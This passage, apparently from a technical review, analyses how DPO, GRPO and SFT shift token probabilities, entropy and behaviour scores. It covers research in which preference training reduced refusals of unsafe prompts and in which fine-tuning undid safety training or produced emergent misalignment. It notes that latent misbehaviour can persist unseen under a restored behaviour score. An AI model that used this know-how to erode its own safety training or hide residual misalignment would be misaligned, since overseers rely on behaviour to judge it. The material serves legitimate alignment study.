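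Squeezing can't explain these drops. The preferred token was already the most likely one, so both the positive gradient on it and the negative gradient on another token should have raised its probability further. The frozen-feature model therefore predicts the wrong direction, and to explain the drops we need the part of the kernel that comes from changes in the features.

Razin and colleagues include that part by treating each context's feature vector as a set of free parameters. For a single context with feature vector $h$, the kernel is then $\|h\|^2 I + WW^\top$, where $W$ is the output matrix with one row $W_i$ per token. If we put this into the one-step formula, the $WW^\top$ part changes the logit of token $i$ in proportion to

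$$W_i \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

Suppose one direction in the output matrix represents how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3, and the rows of "No" and "Never" are otherwise identical. Preferring "No" over "Never" moves the features by −1 along this direction. In units of the step size, this raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 2 and 3. "No" gains 1 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but loses 4 relative to "Yes". The $\|h\|^2$ part raises the logit of "No" directly, so whether "No" becomes less likely depends on the relative size of the two parts.

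Rows of the output matrix often reflect meaning, so the rows of two similar words have much in common. The difference between those rows can point in a direction that has little to do with the preferred word, which is how probability can shift to a word with the opposite meaning.

### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a further term that depends on how similar the model's features are while it processes the two answers. They simplify it to a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

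$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

where $H^+$ is the sum of the feature vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means more similar answers and predicts a larger fall in the preferred one. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

They tested the score by running DPO separately on groups of 512 examples from five levels of CHES. On the UltraFeedback data, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement in all three models. The preferred answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the inner product of the final feature vectors, didn't predict displacement.

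High-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected answers. Over 99% of the inner products between features were positive for Llama-3-8B on this data, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Length could therefore explain part of the score's success in this test.

Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to increase refusals in models that already refused many unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt and was trained to prefer refusals, but in more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. These rates come from sampled answers, so the models' behaviour changed as well as their log-probabilities.

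They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these pairs increased refusals instead of reducing them. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the DPO loss also prevented refusals from falling, but increased them less. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so a developer might get some of the same benefit by dropping pairs in which both answers are of the same type.

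The models had written both answers themselves, so the data was on-policy, but the damage still occurred. This is a problem for any advice to use on-policy data that considers only squeezing. The rejected refusals may have been likely enough to cause little squeezing at first, but they were still very similar to the preferred ones.

### Comparing the two accounts

Razin and colleagues' theory also describes an instantaneous change. It gives the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability changes at a given moment under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The rate depends on the current output matrix and features, and the theorems don't cover how these change during training. Any objection that a one-step analysis is insufficient for squeezing therefore applies here too. The evidence for the claims about whole runs comes from the experiments,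 in which a score taken before training ranked the outcomes correctly.

The two theories also share part of their mathematics. For contexts with features $h_o$ and $h_u$, the identity part of the kernel gives the effect on token $i$ of lowering token $y$ as

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx -\eta\,(h_o \cdot h_u)\,(e_i - p_o) \cdot (e_y - p_u)$$

leaving out DPO's factor $\beta(1-a)$. The last inner product is the coefficient that multiplies each pair of features in Razin and colleagues' theorem, before they simplify it to 1 for the score. If the two contexts have the same predicted probabilities and the tokens differ, it equals $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_i - p_y$. For token 2 in the first table this is 0.085, and half of that is the predicted fall of 0.0425. The coefficient is positive exactly when squeezing makes token $i$ less likely. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive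 in the models and data sets they measured, so squeezing is one of the routes by which displacement can happen in long answers.

The squeezing effect and likelihood displacement are different things, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. The squeezing effect is a way a negative gradient redistributes probability, while likelihood displacement is an outcome of preference training that can have several causes. In the single-token experiments, displacement occurred without squeezing.

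The squeezing effect helps a developer understand why off-policy DPO might make predictions more peaked and why rare rejected answers are risky. It does not identify which preference pairs will do the most damage, and it does not account for what the tokens mean. Razin and colleagues' theory does better on both points, but they acknowledge that for long answers it is hard to say in general what kinds of text will gain probability.

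### A test on vision-language models

In October 2025, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* applied the idea about unlikely rejected answers in a method called cooling-weighted DPO. The method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight approaches 0 when the answer's average log-probability per token is far below a chosen floor, so answers that are already very unlikely under the model contribute almost no negative gradient.

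The model trained here is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is much larger than those in the earlier experiments, and the results are averages over five runs. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, and the last two columns give accuracy in answering questions about images.

| Training | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
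| SFT | 136.5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| Plain DPO | 136.9 | 86.5 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both question tests, while the cooling-weighted version did best on every test. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the weight, based on experiments that removed parts of the method.

That fits the squeezing account, but besides weakening the negative gradient, the cooling weight changes the factor $\beta(1-a)$ on the preferred answer. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 30 and the preferred answer's hasn't changed. Plain DPO then multiplies the preferred answer's residual by about 0.005. With a cooling weight of 0, the factor returns to 0.05, so the positive push is about ten times as strong. The better scores could come from this extra training on good answers.

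The method also includes an altered SFT stage, which the paper describes as keeping rejected answers from becoming too unlikely. But the formula penalises rejected answers for becoming too likely, because the penalty applies when their average negative log-probability drops below a threshold. As written, this stage is closer to the opposite of Ren and Sutherland's remedy than to a test of it.

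## One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so its current probabilities affect a gradient step in two ways. They enter the residual, as in SFT, and they determine which answers the step can use. If the model gives a good answer a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write that answer, so training will almost never raise that probability directly.

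An answer's advantage determines whether the step pushes its probability up or down, and how strongly. In GRPO, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a math problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

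### The change from one sampled token

Suppose the model draws token $k$, and its answer has advantage $A$. The step moves uphill on $A \log p_k$. With frozen features, and with their squared length included in the learning rate $\eta$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z = \eta A\,(e_k - p)$$

This is the SFT step on token $k$ multiplied by $A$. If $A$ is negative, the step is a negative gradient and has the squeezing effect described in the previous section.

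To first order, any token's probability changes by its current value times its centred logit change, so for the sampled token

$$\Delta p_k \approx \eta A\, p_k \Big(1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2\Big) = \eta A\, p_k\, \|e_k - p\|^2$$

The last factor is the squared length of the residual. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same logit change for GRPO and an equivalent expression for the probability.

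With two tokens in the vocabulary, the squared length is $2(1-p_k)^2$. In the table, $\eta = 0.1$, the first token has an advantage of 1, and the other has an advantage of 0.

| Probability of the first token | Change in its log-probability if drawn | Change in its probability if drawn | Average change in its probability over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.196 | +0.00196 | +0.00002 |
| 0.50 | +0.050 | +0.025 | +0.0125 |
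| 0.99 | +0.00002 | +0.00002 | +0.00002 |

A single draw changes a token's log-probability most when the token is rare. But the change in probability is roughly the change in log-probability multiplied by the token's probability, so a rare token's probability rises less than that of a token at 0.50. At 0.99 the probability barely changes, because the residual is close to zero. The same applies to penalties. If a wrong token has probability 0.99, drawing it once with an advantage of −1 lowers its probability by only about 0.00002.

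### One draw and the average over draws

The last column of the table also counts the draws of the other token. When the model draws token $i$, its logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_i$, and when the model draws something else, it falls in proportion to $p_i$. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = \eta\, p_i\,(A_i - \bar A), \qquad \bar A = \sum_j p_j A_j$$

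where the bar marks the average advantage. In the two-token case, the average change in probability is $2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ times the difference between the two advantages. At a probability of 0.01, this is a hundred times smaller than the change after drawing the token, because the model draws it only once in a hundred attempts.

The average is therefore a poor description of a typical step on a rare token. In a group of eight samples, the model has a 92% chance of never drawing a token with probability 0.01. If that token is the only right answer, all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In the other 8% of groups, the update strongly raises the token's probability. A run on a hard problem can thus depend a good deal on when the model first samples the right answer.

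The average also shows why training tends to favour the model's existing preferences. Suppose tokens 1 and 3 in the four-token example, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.10, are both right and the other two are wrong. Both right tokens have the same advantage, but the logit of token 1 rises six times as fast because the model draws it six times as often. The model becomes more likely to produce a right token, and that token is more likely than before to be token 1.

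This requires some tokens to have a higher advantage than others. If every token has the same advantage, $A_i - \bar A$ is zero and the updates cancel on average, even though the model still samples likely tokens most often.

### The change in entropy

Researchers usually measure this loss of variety by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the four-token example it is 1.03, compared with a maximum of 1.39. Differentiating the entropy and using the softmax formula gives

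$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim p}\big(\log p_i,\; \Delta z_i\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens also get the larger logit changes. The step then widens existing differences, and the entropy falls.

To apply this to reinforcement learning, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, put in the average logit change. When the average advantage is zero, the result is

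$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim p}\big(\log p_i,\; p_i A_i\big)$$

Rewarding a token tends to lower the entropy if the token was already likely and to raise it if the token was rare. Cui and colleagues also consider the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the update for how sensitive the probabilities are to the parameters. This adjustment removes the factor $p_i$ from the second part of the covariance.

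This version needs the advantage of every token the model could have drawn. GRPO computes advantages only for the answers the model actually wrote, so Wang and colleagues work with a single sampled token instead:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big), \qquad S_i = p_i\,(H + \log p_i)$$

This is the same covariance, with the logit change from one draw substituted in. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) similarly separates the change into the advantage and a quantity that depends only on the token and the current probabilities.

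In the four-token example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an advantage of 1, the formula gives these changes:

| Token drawn | Probability | First-order change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.118 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.138 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.123 |

These changes add up to zero when weighted by how often the model draws each token. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. To first order, a systematic fall in entropy must therefore come from the advantages. For example, a right answer could earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with the advantage equal to the reward minus its average. The average step then lowers the entropy by 0.050 if only token 1 is right, and raises it by 0.014 if only token 3 is right.

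In the second case, the entropy rises at the first step even though it falls over the whole run. It rises while token 3 catches up with token 1, then falls towards zero as token 3 takes nearly all the probability. The formula is correct at each step, but the covariance changes sign as the probabilities change.

### How well the formulas match measured entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200. Extrapolating the average rate over those 200 steps to the whole run would predict a fall almost nine times as large as the real one.

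To test the covariance formula, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and plotted the covariance beside the fall in entropy at each step. Both were large early in training and then settled at a lower level. The covariance stayed mostly positive, which fits the steady fall in entropy. The evidence for the abstract's claim that the values "matched exactly" is the similar shape of the two curves, but quantities that both shrink during training can look alike for other reasons. They also treated each whole answer as a single action but averaged the entropy over tokens.

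Wang and colleagues tested only the direction of the change. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and, in some runs, kept only the updates on tokens with a positive $S_k$ or only those on tokens with a negative $S_k$. In right answers, keeping the positive ones lowered the entropy and keeping the negative ones raised it. In wrong answers, the effects reversed, as predicted. This is good causal evidence that the score identifies tokens that push entropy up or down. But they recalculated the score throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that scores from the first step predict the final entropy.

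They also used the scores to leave out updates with unusually large effects on entropy, but only for wrong answers. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the better of their two methods averaged 61.9% accuracy on 500 held-out problems, compared with 53.0% for ordinary GRPO. With the smaller model, the best result was 49.7%, compared with 48.0%.

Two other papers report conflicting correlations. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares predicted and measured changes in entropy over 44 intervals between neighbouring checkpoints, taken from 11 runs. The covariance approximation predicted the correct sign in 42 of them, with a correlation of 0.968 and a median error of 12.7%. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy were generally small. The researchers suspect this is because the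 theory assumes plain gradient descent, while their training used a different optimiser.

The optimiser may be part of the reason, although Wang and colleagues used Adam and still got the predicted signs. Noise may also contribute, because each batch contains different prompts and entropy can differ between consecutive batches even if the model hasn't changed. Over a longer interval, the real change is larger and easier to detect. Even the close match between checkpoints covers only one interval at a time, so it doesn't show that the whole run can be predicted from its first step.

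The formulas also leave out clipping. Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and clipping stops these steps from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value at sampling, often by 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first step, because no probability has moved yet, but it does on later steps. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy rose when the researchers removed the upper limit and fell when they removed the lower one. The rise makes sense because the upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens, and making those more likely would spread the probability more evenly.

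Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy and accuracy. In their runs without measures to preserve entropy, the accuracy $R$ on test problems closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and data set. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the curve matched the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The curve converts entropy into accuracy, so one still has to measure or predict the entropy. They also caution that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

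### Effects between different contexts

All these entropy formulas treat the logits after each partial answer as separate parameters. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this and calls it a weak assumption. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) But in a real model, the kernel links different contexts and different tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these links but argue that the effects of single tokens dominate when the learning rate is small. A small learning rate makes the squared terms small, but it shrinks the direct effect and the effects between contexts by the same factor, so it can't make the effects between contexts negligible by comparison.

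*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* uses the kernel to explain why models become more confident. Because feature vectors tend to point in similar directions, the output-layer part of the kernel spreads a push on a sampled token to almost every other context. The paper argues that rewarding sampled tokens sharpens the model's predictions because the model was already likely to write them. But as in a single context, these pushes cancel on average if all answers receive the same reward, so the explanation also requires more likely answers to receive higher rewards.

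The experiments in that paper trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT and then with GRPO against a reward model. First-token entropy fell from epoch to epoch, and the sampled answers became more alike in meaning and style. After one epoch on data split by reward, the average first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. This difference fits the explanation, but it could have existed before training, since a model's output may already have lower entropy on easy prompts.

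The output layer also finished changing earlier than the rest of the network. This led to a two-stage method that trains only the output layer first and then the whole model. The first stage barely improved the reward, but the reward rose more in the next epoch than with ordinary GRPO.

### Wrong answers that share steps with right ones

GRPO can also make a valid step less likely. In the group of eight answers, suppose that one right answer and all six wrong ones take the same first step, while the other right answer starts differently. If the answers have equal length, the total weight on the shared step is 1.73 − 6 × 0.577, or about −1.73, so the update lowers that step's probability. The later steps of that right answer still have positive weight, but the model is now less likely to reach them.

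In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng and colleagues examined how individual gradient updates on one sampled answer shift the probability of another, to study how wrong answers can hold down the probability of right ones. Peng, Ren and colleagues value the detail of this kind of analysis in *Beyond the Sampled Token* (October 2025, revised 2026), but object that it misses how the model's probabilities change cumulatively over a run.

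### Tracking the most likely tokens through a run

Peng and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities repeatedly during training. At each position in the sampled answers, they recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next token, the second most likely and so on, then averaged the values for each rank across positions. They consider entropy too coarse because two very different distributions can have the same entropy.

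With ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average log-probability of the top token rose almost to 0, while the second token's fell below −8 (a probability of about 0.0003) and the third's fell below −10. The probability became even more concentrated when the model trained only on right answers. Training only on wrong answers slowed the concentration but did not stop it, which fits the squeezing effect.

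The ranks don't identify particular tokens. If the second most likely token overtakes the first, the two swap ranks, and the curves can't show which token is now first. The positions also come from the model's current answers. As those answers become more predictable, the averages include fewer positions where several next tokens are plausible, so part of the trend may reflect a change in the text the model writes.

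Peng and colleagues then tried to preserve the probability of the leading alternative tokens. Their method, candidate-aware support preservation (CaSP), shares a small part of each positive update among the three most likely tokens. It also penalises the top token slightly more when it appears in a wrong answer. For mathematics, both changes apply only to the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each answer.

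The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average scores on six mathematics tests. The first column is the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem, and the second is the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| Right answers only | 39.5% | 72.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 39.5% | 80.3% |
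| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

GRPO made the model much more reliable on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve with many attempts. CaSP improved both. Its advantage over training on wrong answers alone is only 0.2 percentage points with 256 attempts, but 3.9 points with one. The results suggest that preserving likely alternatives helps, although CaSP can't recover a useful step that the model has ranked below the top three.

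## From token probabilities to behaviour

The formulas in the previous sections predict how a step changes the probabilities of tokens or fixed answers. Developers usually want to know how often the model will do something, such as refuse a harmful request or solve a problem correctly. Large changes in token probabilities can leave that frequency unchanged, while a small change at the right token can change it substantially.

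If training lowers the log-probability of every token in a 200-token refusal by 0.01, the refusal's total log-probability falls by 2, and the model is about 7.4 times less likely to write that exact refusal. But the model may still refuse just as often, because the lost probability can go to other refusals that differ by a word or two.

With greedy decoding, the output changes only when another token overtakes the most probable one. In the invented example about New Zealand's capital, the step made "Wellington" less probable, but its margin (its lead in log-probability over the strongest rival) grew from 1.0 to 1.2. The margin grew because the log-probability of "Auckland" fell even more and "Canberra" only became as probable as "Auckland". The greedy answer is therefore further from changing than it was before the step.

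Some researchers score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first token, without letting the model write an answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares these scores with the answers that instruction-tuned models actually write, and reports that the scores badly misrepresent the written answers. The problem is most worrying for sensitive topics, where the model is likely to refuse and may not begin its reply with any of the three letters.

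### A score for behaviour

Huang and colleagues replace the probability of one answer with the total probability of all answers that have a given property. They call this the alignment score, but the property can be anything a judge can recognise, including bad behaviour, so "behaviour score" is a more neutral name:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

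Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ that have the property, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. We can't list every possible refusal, but we can easily estimate the score by sampling answers and having a judge, often another model, decide which ones have the property. If the true score is 50%, an estimate from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The judge's mistakes add further error, which more samples don't remove.

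### One-token answers

The score is easiest to follow when an answer is a single token and some tokens count as refusals. $S$ is then the sum of their probabilities. Let $b^+$ be the average logit change of the refusal tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and $b^-$ the same average for all other tokens. To first order, each token's probability changes by its current value times its centred logit change. Adding this up over the refusals gives

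$$\Delta S \approx S\,\big(b^+ - [S\,b^+ + (1-S)\,b^-]\big) = S(1-S)\,(b^+ - b^-)$$

The same change in logits therefore changes the score by very different amounts depending on where the score starts. If the logits of refusals rise by 0.1 relative to the others, the score rises by about 0.025 from a starting value of 0.5, but by only about 0.001 from 0.99.

A model that nearly always refuses can therefore look stable even as training brings it closer to a sharp drop in its refusal rate. The table shows the effect of lowering the logits of all refusal tokens by 0.1 relative to the other tokens at every step.

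| Steps | Refusal rate | Rate predicted by extending the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| 40 | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| 60 | 19.7% | 93.1% |

In this example the log-odds, $\log[S/(1-S)]$, fall by exactly 0.1 at each step, so they are easier to extrapolate than the refusal rate. But they are hard to measure when the refusal rate is near 99%. In 1,000 sampled answers, a tester would expect about 10 non-refusals at the start and about 27 after ten steps.

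An average over many prompts can also hide how sensitive the model is. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01, so its average is 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt raises that average by only about 0.001, whereas it would rise by about 0.025 if the model refused every prompt with probability 0.5.

### Answers of several tokens

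In a longer answer, a change in one token's probability matters only if the model gets that far, and only if the choice of token affects how the answer turns out. Huang and colleagues put both conditions into one formula:

$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l} \sum_{y_{<l}} \pi(y_{<l} \mid x) \sum_i q_l(i)\,\Delta\pi(i \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The prefix $y_{<l}$ is the answer so far, and $\pi(y_{<l} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes it. The quantity $q_l(i)$ is the probability that the finished answer will have the property if token $i$ comes next.

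Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. Of the answers that begin with "Sorry", 98% are refusals, compared with 10% of those that begin with "Sure", so the score is 0.892. If training moves five percentage points of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", the score falls by 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.044. If training instead makes the model five percentage points more likely to refuse after "Sure", the score rises by only 0.005, because only 10% of answers begin with "Sure".

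The model generates the prefixes in this formula itself, so the formula avoids the problem with teacher forcing on the observed side, although the training side still uses the data set's text. Huang and colleagues link the larger weights of short prefixes to earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. But the weights of all the prefixes at each position add up to one, so the weighting alone doesn't make early positions more important than late ones.

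The values of $q$ can be almost the same for tokens with very different probabilities. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with a chosen token and let it write the rest as usual. On average, the most probable first token had a probability of 65.3% and the twentieth most probable had 0.0013%, a difference of about 50,000 times. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when it started with the most probable token and 85.4% when it started with the twentieth. According to the formula, moving ten percentage points of probability from the first of these tokens to the second would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The first token did change the wording of the rest of the solution, so it might affect other properties of the answers more than it affects accuracy. The result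 also depends on the model. In the base version of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy declined for less probable first tokens, while in the instruction-tuned version it changed much less.

Other tokens decide the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took an answer by GPT-3.5 and, at each token position, inserted the most probable alternatives, sampled many continuations and recorded the final answers, which amounts to estimating $q$. For one question about an actress, the correct name remained the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At the next token, almost all continuations switched to a wrong name. They found many such "forking tokens" across seven tasks, and some were just punctuation marks. The one-step formula gives the change in a token's probability, but finding out whether that token is a fork requires sampling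 continuations.

If we write the formula in terms of logits, the factor from the one-token case returns at every position:

$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l} \sum_{y_{<l}} \pi(y_{<l} \mid x)\; S_l(1-S_l)\;(\tilde\pi_l^+ - \tilde\pi_l^-)\cdot \Delta z_l$$

Here $S_l$ is the probability that an answer with this prefix will have the property. The vector $\tilde\pi_l^+$ contains the next-token probabilities among answers with the property, and $\tilde\pi_l^-$ contains those among answers without it. Once the model has written most of a refusal, $S_l$ is close to 1, so logit changes after that point have almost no effect on the score.

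### The driving and rebound terms

To find the effect of a training step, Huang and colleagues insert the logit change from the one-step formula, $-\eta K G$. In supervised fine-tuning, the residual $G$ is the model's distribution minus the data's distribution $p$. They call the part that contains the data the driving force and the part that contains the model's own distribution the rebound force. For one-token answers and a kernel equal to the identity matrix, the result is

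$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving}}\; \underbrace{-\,S\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound}}\Big]$$

The driving term is positive if the training data overlap more with the model's refusals than with its other answers. The sums of squares measure how concentrated the probability is within each group. The first sum is 1 if the model has only one way of refusing, and 0.1 if it divides its refusals evenly among ten tokens. In longer answers, the kernel links every prefix the model writes with every prefix in the training data, and both terms add up over all pairs of positions.

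In the four-token example, if tokens 1 and 3, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.10, are refusals, the score is 0.70. Training on token 3 as before gives a driving term of 0.143 and an opposing rebound term of −0.312. Their sum, multiplied by the learning rate of 0.5 and by 0.70 × 0.30, predicts that the score will fall by 0.018. The actual fall is smaller, from 0.700 to 0.691. Training on a refusal made refusals less likely overall because token 1 lost more probability than token 3 gained. In a real model, the kernel would probably link two similar refusals, which could turn the fall into a rise.

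The names of the terms can mislead. The rebound term is one of the two terms in the difference between the data and the model's predictions, so it can't change the score without a training step. If the training data have the same distribution as the model's answers, the two terms cancel. The rebound term also doesn't depend on the model's earlier state. If both groups of answers are equally narrow, it pushes the score towards 0.5 from either side. In that case, if a model refused 20% of requests before training and now refuses 40%, the rebound term would push the score further up, away from where it started.

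### Learning, unlearning and relearning

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after a warm-up on general instructions. They used SFT in up to three stages: the first taught a behaviour, the second trained on data with the opposite behaviour, and the third returned to the first stage's data. The behaviours were safe answers to harmful requests, positive or negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in a narrow area makes a model misbehave much more widely. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its base version already had some safety training.

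Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as "consistency evidence". The distributions and kernels in the driving and rebound terms are too large to measure in the models they tested, so the experiments could only show whether the scores moved as the theory predicts. The theorem covers a single step. To apply it to a whole run, they assume the kernel stays relatively stable. The training also used AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent.

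In the second stage, the scores quickly returned to their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned to give safe answers became unsafe again, and a few steps of training on good advice greatly reduced emergent misalignment. These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for the rebound term. The second stage trained directly against the behaviour learned in the first, so the driving term alone could have reversed it.

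Huang and colleagues also conclude from the formula that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are easier to reverse. That doesn't hold for the score in the simplest case, with one refusal token and one complying token. A gradient step on the complying token changes the score by $-2\eta S^2(1-S)$, so the score falls fastest when it is about 67%, roughly 15 times as fast as at 99%.

#### Varied and uniform refusals

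To test the effect of narrowness, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The first set repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten similar sentences, the third contained full answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth contained those same answers rewritten in ten styles. In the second stage, the models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they started at the same safety rate. This happened whether the second stage used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

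The ordinary instructions are the better test, because their driving term should be small. But they don't fully isolate the rebound term, because that term also depends on how the model answers the training prompts. A model trained on a single refusal sentence may start giving it in reply to harmless requests too. Training on ordinary instruction data would then lower that sentence's probability after harmless requests and, through the kernel, after harmful ones.

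The simplest version of the formula supports the faster reversal. If the second stage's data match the model's own unsafe answers, the bracket equals $-S$ times the sum of the two narrowness values, so narrower refusals disappear faster. But if the first stage's data match the model's own refusals, the bracket equals $1-S$ times the same sum, so the model should also learn narrow refusals faster. In the experiments, however, narrow data led to lower safety rates by the end of the first stage. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger rebound, but in the simple case the driving term grows even more. The four data sets also differ in the length and content of their answers, which could affect both stages.

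#### Relearning from the same score

In the three-stage experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the length of the first stage, then picked the point in the second stage where the behaviour score was closest to its original value. Starting from that point, models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safety, film reviews and emergent misalignment, in all the models tested. So a model can regain its original behaviour score and still be easier to train into misbehaviour than a model that never misbehaved. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against judging a model's alignment by its behaviour alone.

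Their explanation is that the second stage can restore the total probability of a group of answers without restoring how the model divides it among them. Suppose two models each refuse with probability 0.2, always with refusal A or refusal B, and both give the same reply when they don't refuse. The first model gives A a probability of 0.18 and B 0.02, and the second gives A 0.02 and B 0.18. The score and the rebound term are the same for both models. But if the developer trains them on refusal A, the driving term is 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. With the identity kernel, the first step raises the refusal rate about twice as much in the first model.

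They checked for such leftovers by measuring the log-probability of the first-stage data after the score had returned to its original value. The table gives the log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| First-stage data | Original model | After a first stage of 128 steps and reversal | After a first stage of 1,024 steps and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
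| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |

The model with the longest first stage gives a 100-token safe answer a log-probability about 34 higher than the original model does. This makes it hundreds of trillions of times more likely to write that exact answer, but the two models' measured safety rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

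Part of the difference may come from the second stage. A model that trains on negative film reviews also learns how film reviews are written, which makes positive ones more likely than they were in the original model. Comparing short and long first stages avoids most of this problem. The gains in that comparison are all smaller, about 0.02 per token for the film reviews and the misaligned answers and 0.10 for the safe answers. Even so, a longer first stage may have needed a longer second stage to undo it. Training a control model on only the second stage's data, for the same number of steps, would show how much of the increase came from that stage.

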